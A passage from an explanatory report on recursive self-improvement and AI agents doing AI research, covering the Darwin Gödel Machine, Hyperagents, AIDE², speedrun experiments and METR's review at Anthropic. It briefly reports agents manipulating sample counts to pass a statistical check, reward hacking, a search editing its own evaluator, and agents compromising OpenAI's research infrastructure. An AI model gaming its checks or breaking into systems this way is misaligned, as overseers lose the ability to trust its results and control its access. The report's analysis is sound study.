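Here $\alpha$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and $n$ is how many of its children can still edit code. An agent that solved half the tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solved 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the DGM is almost as likely to pick it.

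OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code to produce a child. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best children attempt another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score.

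The researchers wrote o1's instructions and the rules for choosing parents, and the DGM cannot change either. They also let o1 see the hidden tests for the failed task, which could have led it to build the answers into the child. They inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### What 80 iterations achieved

The team ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems reported in Python software projects) and Polyglot (programming exercises in several languages). The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the best evolved agent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The SWE-bench score was close to that of the best open human-designed agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked.

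The Polyglot figures are for the full benchmark. The same agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and the gap suggests that the search partly overfitted to those tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from tasks used in the search, so it is probably somewhat inflated too.

An experienced engineer would recognize many of the changes. The editing tool could now show chosen lines and replace a single piece of text. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best one. This last change probably makes the agent use more computation on each task, as well as use it better.

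The researchers also ran weakened versions to see which parts of the DGM mattered (scores are for the tasks used in the search, in percent):

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

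In one version of the DGM, the first agent made every change to the other agents and stayed unchanged, so there was no self-improvement. That version still achieved about three-fifths of the full DGM's gain. Self-modification accounts for the remaining 10 or 11 points.

The last row overstates the archive's importance, because that version had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A fairer comparison is the version that always built on its best agent, which fell about 8 to 10 points short of the full system. The archive seems to matter more here than in the outside comparisons of systems like AlphaEvolve. One plausible reason is that a bad edit to an agent can impair its ability to make the next edit, which isn't a risk when the system is editing a circle-packing program.

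A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, probably because more of their agents were broken and never reached the expensive tests. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simpler ones would have done on the same budget.

### Transfer, and a weak starting point

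Zhang and colleagues then ran the evolved scaffolds with other language models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 23.0% to 33.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini doing the test tasks, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only a little over one point each.

Transfer between benchmarks was also lopsided. The SWE-bench scaffold scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, while the Polyglot scaffold reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench. In another test, a DGM trained only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one trained on all the languages.

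The 40-point gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker evidence that scaffolds matter than it looks, because its size depends on how bad the starting agent was. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified for the same model inside mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal, human-written scaffold. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different samples of tasks, but it suggests that most of the DGM's gain came from catching up with a simple, well-made scaffold, and that it finished several points ahead.

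### Iterative and recursive self-improvement

In iterative self-improvement, a fixed procedure makes one change after another, so a system can improve many times without getting better at improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive when a change that the system keeps also alters how it produces the next change. The DGM meets this test because the modified agent writes the next modification. The version in which the first agent made every change is only iterative.

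Passing the test doesn't mean that recursion helps. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses Duan and colleagues' distinction between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural when an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective when that change leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. The DGM's recursion is clearly structural. Its advantage over the fixed programmer is some evidence that its recursion is also effective, but their unequal costs weaken that evidence.

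The DGM also depends on the fact that its test and its method of self-improvement are both coding, so an agent that scores higher should be better at improving itself. If the test were writing poetry, an agent could raise its score without getting better at editing its own code.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to remove this dependence. Their system, first released in March 2026, puts two agents into one program. A task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper, and a meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. The system drops the DGM's fixed step, in which o1 followed the researchers' instructions for diagnosing failures.

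On Polyglot, Hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, without any parts made specially for coding. The researchers also ran it on two very different tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On papers kept out of the search, its median accuracy over five runs was 71%, against 63% for an existing AI reviewer. On the robot task, it learned to write rewards for walking forward, and was then tested on writing rewards that would get the robot's body as high as possible. It nearly always wrote ones that made the robot jump, whereas a hand-adapted DGM often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. Overall, though, the difference between Hyperagents and the adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task.

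The most interesting experiment asked whether the meta agent had learned something general about improving agents. The researchers took programs that had evolved on papers and robots and moved them to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent, and measured how much the best version gained over the starting one:

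| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in a similar test. The evolved meta agents had written a tracker to record which versions helped and a memory to store their conclusions. In one memory entry, a meta agent noted that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and planned a correction. So an outer loop had improved the procedure that improves agents, which is meta-learning in the broad sense even though no weights changed.

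The size of the gain is misleading, however. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so a large part of the 0.63 may come from fixing the format. The benefit also looks smaller in a longer run on the same task. After 200 iterations with every part free to change, the system reached 0.64 when it started from the transferred programs and 0.61 when it started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. A better improver clearly gave the search a head start, but it is unknown whether it also raises the level the search eventually reaches, as compounding improvement would require.

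Zhang and colleagues write that the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, people also fixed the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded", and uses "open-ended" only for systems that also change the criteria for improvement. Hyperagents is bounded by that definition, even though it keeps an archive of earlier agents.

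Later systems from 2026 give a better idea of how much an editable improver helps. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote instruction files for their tasks and, every few rounds, also rewrote the files that told them how to diagnose failures and propose edits. With the same frozen model, this beat rewriting only the task files by 6.4 and 8.1 points on two question-answering benchmarks, and by 1.9 points on a third benchmark where the model was already near the maximum. These gains are useful but much smaller than the jump from 0.0 to 0.63.

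*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports that an agent's score on coding benchmarks doesn't always match its potential for further self-improvement. The paper's search method favors agents whose descendants do well.

Human design of the outer loop also still helps. Hyperagents developed its own memory, but one designed by people seems to work better. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a Hyperagents-style search a shared record of which kinds of change had helped and which had hurt, so that one branch need not repeat another's mistakes. The system found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer iterations and matched or beat the Hyperagents scores.

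### A research agent improved by a research agent

Coding benchmarks and paper reviews are some distance from frontier AI development. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) came closer. It describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves a machine learning research agent.

In the inner loop, the research agent receives code and a score to raise, such as a model's accuracy. It proposes edits one after another, seeing a public score for each, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. It then submits the version it thinks is best. In the outer loop, another agent reads how earlier research agents performed and rewrites the current best agent. The new agent replaces the old one only if it earns a higher grade on the whole set of tasks.

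That grade comes from private data that the research agent never sees. An agent therefore gains nothing by overfitting the public score, and the fixed budget stops it from winning by spending more. The hidden grade affected selection, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. (Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites.) Since even a hidden grade can mislead after 99 attempts to beat it, Srikanth and colleagues also used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

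| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather simulation) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent in every comparison. It was about level with the production agent on the two machine learning benchmarks and clearly better on the contest puzzles, where the production agent did no better than the starting agent. The weather result rests on one task with three runs. The evolved agents found their solutions in every run, while the production agent found a comparable one in at most one run.

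The final agent divided its effort among five styles of solution and no longer always refined its best candidate. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, making the prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Srikanth and colleagues tested it for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On a separate set of GPU programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, though the agent had not been selected for this.

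One rule the agent acquired to avoid lucky high scores never changed which candidate it submitted. Another change fixed one task's scoring script, which had crashed whenever any test failed. This repair was legitimate, but it means the search could edit part of its own evaluator, and a harmful edit there could have corrupted the selection.

In the eight-day run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting. The research agent improved, but the production agent, both language models, the tasks and the selection rule stayed the same. By the survey's test, this is iterative self-improvement rather than the recursion promised in the paper's title.

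In a separate "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues did try recursion by having an agent from the middle of the run take over the outer loop. They compared it with the production agent over three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent seemed to get there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but they call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few, and they say that more would cost too much. Matching the production agent is respectable for an agent that no person designed, but it is not yet evidence that research agents can speed up their own improvement.

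### Will the next model make the gains unnecessary?

The main objection to this work is that the language model's weights are frozen. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that, for software agents, "recursive self-improvement" has come to mean loops that improve something outside the model. The model supplies both the ability to solve the tasks and the ideas for changing the scaffold. If the next model already handles files well, checks its own work and keeps useful notes, its release may make months of scaffold search useless.

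Past upgrades support the objection. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 within one scaffold raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 24 points compared with the DGM's 30. The choice of scaffold also seems to matter less for stronger models. Scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The survey lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models, so their true range may be wider.

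*HarnessX* (2026) evolved scaffolds for several models and found the same pattern. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 points, GPT-5.4 gained 21 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11. But the order reversed on a customer service benchmark where Qwen already scored 93.5%, with Qwen gaining 1 point and GPT-5.4 gaining 14.5. So gains shrink because models have less room to improve, and a stronger model may have plenty of room again on harder tasks.

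Weco's team tested whether the gains would last by putting newer models into the first and last scaffolds from its search. On the contest puzzles, the gains carried over to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both much stronger than the Gemini 3 Flash model used in the search. Flash in the evolved scaffold outscored Fable 5 in the starting one, 1,858 to 1,796. Each run had the same $20 budget, which favors a cheap model because it can make more attempts. On the machine learning contests, however, the evolved scaffold gave Fable 5 no measurable advantage.

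*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also found that a developer-written scaffold still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. One small change to its instructions raised average scores in all four setups of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and in seven of eight maze comparisons, but had little effect on a test of command-line work. The change also increased token use, and the paper leaves open whether scaffolds help by using information better or only by using more computation. If the gain comes mostly from computation, searching for clever scaffolds is an inefficient way to get it. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and others in which automatic scaffold search, given the same budgets, did not consistently beat letting the model use more computation on each answer.

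Theory gives a reason to expect some scaffolds to last. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure inside its network. A model of the same size may therefore be unable to absorb, through training, a scaffold that runs a long search and records which branches failed. But a successor model is often larger and usually reasons for longer before it answers, and either change might let it absorb the procedure.

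On this evidence, gains from managing a long search under a budget are the most likely to last through a model upgrade, and those from repairing poor tools the least. An improved scaffold can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last long, because a developer with a widely used coding agent could easily spend $22,000 and two weeks on a new search for every model. According to the survey, companies' own scaffolds already beat the best open ones by 2 to 4 points with models of the same generation. But none of the companies has reported finding its scaffold through a search like the DGM, and Weco's team warns that its evolved agents are complicated, hard to interpret and awkward to put into a product.

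Even if the search recovered its cost with every release, it would improve only the code around the model, and the large jumps would still come from training. The DGM's designers want to remove this limit by letting an agent rewrite its own training script. The method allows this, since a training script is also code. The obstacle is again the cost of each test, because testing a new training script requires training a model with it, whereas testing a DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost only about $350.

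## AI agents that run AI research: Recursive, OpenAI and Anthropic

Testing a rewritten training script takes little compute if the model is small enough to train in minutes. During 2026 several groups let agents work on such small models, sometimes for days without help. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic gave agents a growing share of the work on their frontier models. The small experiments are easier to interpret because anyone can see what the agent changed and how the score moved.

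### The autoresearch cycle

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, published a simple version called autoresearch. A coding agent gets a page of instructions and the training code for a small language model. It edits the code, trains the model for a few minutes and measures the error on text the model didn't train on. If the error fell, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code. Then it tries another edit.

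Suppose the error is 1.020. The agent raises the learning rate, the error falls to 1.013, and the agent keeps the change. It then widens the network, and the error rises to 1.031 because the bigger network processes less text in the time allowed. The agent undoes that change.

This is the same idea as the script that tries ten learning rates, but with a far better source of suggestions. The agent can change almost anything in the code, and its language model was trained on much of the published research. The cycle keeps only the best version so far, without an archive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine performed worse when run that way. The score measures how well a network learns in a fixed time, so the search selects for better learning, whereas AlphaEvolve's search for a faster Gemini kernel selected only for speed.

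### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

People had been doing the same thing by hand since 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest built on Karpathy's compact code for training a model like GPT-2. Contestants compete for the shortest time to train a network with 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its validation loss, the error on unseen web text, falls to 3.28. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

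Most of that speedup came from catching up with published research. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training about 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Together these multiply to about 32, though the sorting is a matter of judgment because some adaptations are close to inventions. New ideas became more common as the contestants used up the old ones. A third of the records after the first 20 relied on a new idea, compared with one of the first 20.

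That one was Muon, an optimizer later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So a contest on a tiny model can produce a method for training very large ones, though people rather than AI agents found Muon.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agent Hiverge improved how the chips share work and adjusted some of the network's skip connections. Locus merged the steps of the loss calculation into one faster kernel, and Aster improved how kernels read memory. Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

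These improvements are useful but modest. Many recent human records are no deeper, but four is a small sample, and the teams didn't disclose how much computation the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people steered them.

In June 2026 Recursive, which Clune co-founded, reported that its system had cut the speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. It also reported lowering the validation loss on NanoChat, Karpathy's small program for training a chatbot, from 0.9372 to 0.9109. Both reductions are about 2.8%. The first 77 speedrun records cut the time by an average of just over 4% each, although early gains were much easier to find.

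A 2.8% speedup is harder to achieve than it sounds when dozens of people have already worked on the record. But it is also about what a good round of tuning would give, and far from a new idea on the scale of Muon. The speedup alone can't show how original the changes were, so it helps to look at many agents working on the same problem whose full research records are open.

### What 153 runs found

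The largest such test is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, which covers 153 runs with 18 models. The company used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster code doesn't help and the network has to learn more from each step. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human submission needed 2,600. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access, and was told that a better recipe existed.

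To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds. A checking program that the agent couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. This threshold was slightly stricter than the nominal 3.28, so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier runs had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

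| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The run lengths differ because the researchers launched at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when the researchers compared models on equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written. Small gaps between models mean little because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank one above the other.

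Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The winning changes included limits on the size of weights and updates, a learning rate that stays high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. Nearly every model found the same changes, all of which resemble published techniques.

The models differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. A change that saves 20 steps is hard to distinguish from noise, and weaker models often dropped an idea after a single run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization because of its own scaling bugs. Stronger models tested borderline results from three starting points and used eight only when the results looked promising. They also retested failed ideas whenever the recipe changed, since an idea that did nothing before might now help. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes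 that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful alone but helpful together.

The instructions also contained a slightly inflated estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting that estimate, and those runs cluster at the top of the results.

So the gains came from tuning, in the broad sense that includes carefully combining known techniques. Human researchers spend much of their week on this kind of work. Prime Intellect's researchers were surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether the contest or the models were responsible. An agent that has to lower one number, and has good known ways to do it, has little reason to try something unusual.

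Agents have done worse on other tests. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark from the company Intology in which agents had about 2.7 days on one machine and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The tests used different models, time limits and starting points, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a figure like 81.7% depends on the test.

### Wins that don't carry over

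A recipe that wins on a model with 124 million weights may do nothing for a frontier model. Prime Intellect's researchers say they have no strong conviction that methods from their speedrun would scale. Muon did scale, which is the best reason to take such contests seriously, but one success among 77 records is weak evidence of how often that happens.

According to tokenfeed's *claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and a server that scored their results. The agents looked for better ways for a weak AI model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. In five days, for $18,000, they reached a nearly perfect score and beat a team of human researchers. Anthropic then tried the winning method on a production model and found no statistically significant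 improvement.

This is another case of meta-overfitting, because the agents optimized for the score and models they had. It suggests that the hardest part of automating AI research may be building a small test that identifies the methods that also work best at full scale.

### OpenAI: how much of the work agents finish

Frontier laboratories run their own large tests, so agents there can affect the real models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

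Usage rose quickly. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organization ran 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median at $2,400 a day.

The November report also estimates how often agents complete the work they are given. In October, they completed without help 46% of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

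According to the September report, OpenAI produces estimates of this kind with an AI classifier that reads the record of each session, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would take a person. The company leaves out sessions whose outcome is unclear. If the November figures came from a similar process, they contain errors in both the success judgments and the time estimates, and they describe only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more of it, which raises the success rate without any change in the agents. They may also delegate harder work, which lowers the rate. OpenAI's data suggest that this second effect is real, since researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

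Doubling in seven months is impressive either way, but at 46%, people still have a lot to do. If the outcomes were independent, agents would complete a project of three such tasks in a row without help about one time in ten. For tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes in the months before September needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI doesn't equate this with the pace of research. It notes that as agents take over some tasks, the ones that resist automation take up more of researchers' time and limit overall progress. If agents made four-fifths of the work instantaneous, for example, the rest would still take as long as before, so research could go at most five times faster. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had also grown, so the agents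 can't be credited with the whole increase.

OpenAI has also had trouble controlling its agents. On July 20, it temporarily shut down the service that runs its training jobs after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. An agent that can break into the systems around it may also be able to reach the evaluator that scores its work.

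### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI did its own measurements. The most thorough outside study of a frontier laboratory is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describe the study in some detail.

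The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

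Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This estimate is a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, and the public can see only one of them in any detail.

That one is a benchmark index. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025:

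$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

METR's main analysis estimated that progress over the last year was 1.9 times as fast as before. It also included models that Anthropic never released, each dated by when most employees could use it. Including them made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

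The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range better reflects the uncertainty in the benchmark evidence.

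When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also notes that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that the strongest models are near the top of many benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

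### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR reached its figure partly by elimination, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026 METR thought AI had become the main cause, but Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and METR calls its number substantially uncertain.

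One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

Twelve times faster staff and models that improve twice as fast can both be true. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated the compute needed to repeat evolution, works through the reason. She is now at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute goes into training it and on how well the training methods use that compute. Let $c$ be the yearly growth that comes from more training compute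 and $s$ the growth that comes from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires methods to improve $k$ times faster, where

$$ks + c = 2(s+c), \qquad k = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If methods and compute used to contribute equally, $k$ is 3. If methods contributed twice as much as compute, it is 2.5. Cotra settles on 2 to 3 because AI may not account for the whole speedup.

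Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Let $L$ be the factor by which labor speeds up and $E$ the factor by which experiment compute grows beyond its usual trend. If the two matter equally, then

$$k = L^{1/2}\,E^{1/2}$$

With no extra experiment compute, $E$ is 1 and $L$ is $k^2$, so labor has to be 4 to 9 times faster. Cotra raises this to about 10, because a faster search uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. That is close to the factor of 12 from the Slack polls.

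Karthik Tadepalli objects to the assumption about experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula with weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. As a rough check, if labor and experiment compute both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

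The difference also affects Cotra's estimate. If experiment compute had grown as much as labor, $E$ would equal $L$, and researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times faster to produce the same result, so the Slack figure would be far too high.

Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic would have had reason to do. His case is plausible, and METR's confident finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because compute for experiments is a separate budget. But how much progress is credited to agents rather than chips depends partly on how it is counted. If the company bought extra chips because agents had made them worth buying, the agents caused some of the progress that came from those chips. The research claim depends on how much faster models would improve if agents got better and the chips stayed the same, which neither calculation settles.

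AI makes Anthropic's progress about 20% faster if the acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for half of it, and about 80% faster if the acceleration is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it. Either would be a larger effect on frontier training than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved for Gemini.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted material, and it said readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

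It is reasonable to trust METR on this up to a point, because it kept control of its methods and conclusions and published the facts that count against trusting it. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions.

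The redactions have already hidden an important difference. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible overall. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

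### A search over learners, or research done faster?

In autoresearch and the speedrun, agents change the training code, and the changes are selected by loss or step count. No change that an agent found this way has been documented in a frontier model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents write code, run experiments and monitor training for the frontier models themselves, but they mostly do pieces of work that people have asked for, and people select the results partly by score. As of October, according to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet contribute much to the stages of training that matter most, though some researchers had seen early hints that this might change soon.

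Autoresearch is an explicit outer-loop search. A laboratory can arguably be described the same way, because agents are making its research more like a search. A researcher who needed two days to implement each idea had to guess which few were worth trying. If implementing one takes minutes, she can try 50 and keep those that score best, so testing replaces some of her judgment. Human involvement doesn't rule out this description, since people chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote its scoring functions, and it is still clearly a search.

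The case against is that people still make the most important selections, outside any automated loop. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. A frontier run also combines many changes, and somebody has to decide which small results to believe. As long as people decide that, a laboratory with thousands of agents is doing what DeepSeek's engineers did when they kept one feature and replaced another, but with much more help. It is still improving a recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

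The second description fits the laboratories better for now, because they run many small outer loops inside a research program that people direct. But that can change without an announcement, since a researcher who accepts an agent's recommendation nearly every time has in practice handed over the decision. OpenAI's measure, which sorts the text that agents write by type of work, may not catch this. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of that text, but choosing a direction takes few words even when it determines everything that follows.

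The evidence for open-endedness is weaker. A speedrun has a fixed target, and the agents' results seem to fail the novelty condition. Prime Intellect's researchers, who know the field well, could follow what the agents did and found almost nothing new in it. A frontier laboratory as a whole comes closer to being open-ended, since every new model changes which problems are worth working on and its researchers keep finding things that surprise their colleagues. But much of that novelty comes from people, and the published evidence doesn't show how much the agents contribute.

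Agents' lack of original ideas may not slow progress much. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, even though the agents in question mostly help people with known kinds of work. Careful tuning, done much faster and on a frontier laboratory's budget, could keep improving models for some time. It would run into trouble if the remaining gains depended on ideas like Muon. An agent would then need a way to tell that a strange idea deserves a month of work while its score is still worse than the baseline. The best agents in the speedrun took a small step in that direction by keeping weak results and testing them again.

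## Forecasts, investments and the observations that would test them

Clune, Silver and Schmidhuber all now work with companies betting on some version of their ideas. Startups working on recursive self-improvement raised more than $3 billion in the half year to October 2026 and more than $5 billion since January, by an incomplete count in Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026).

### Who is betting on which claim

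Recursive makes the most sweeping promise. The company announced that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. It launched publicly on May 13, 2026, with $650 million from investors who valued it at $4.65 billion, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its eight founders include Clune, chief executive Richard Socher, and Tim Rocktäschel, who led open-endedness research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote Hughes and colleagues' 2024 paper.

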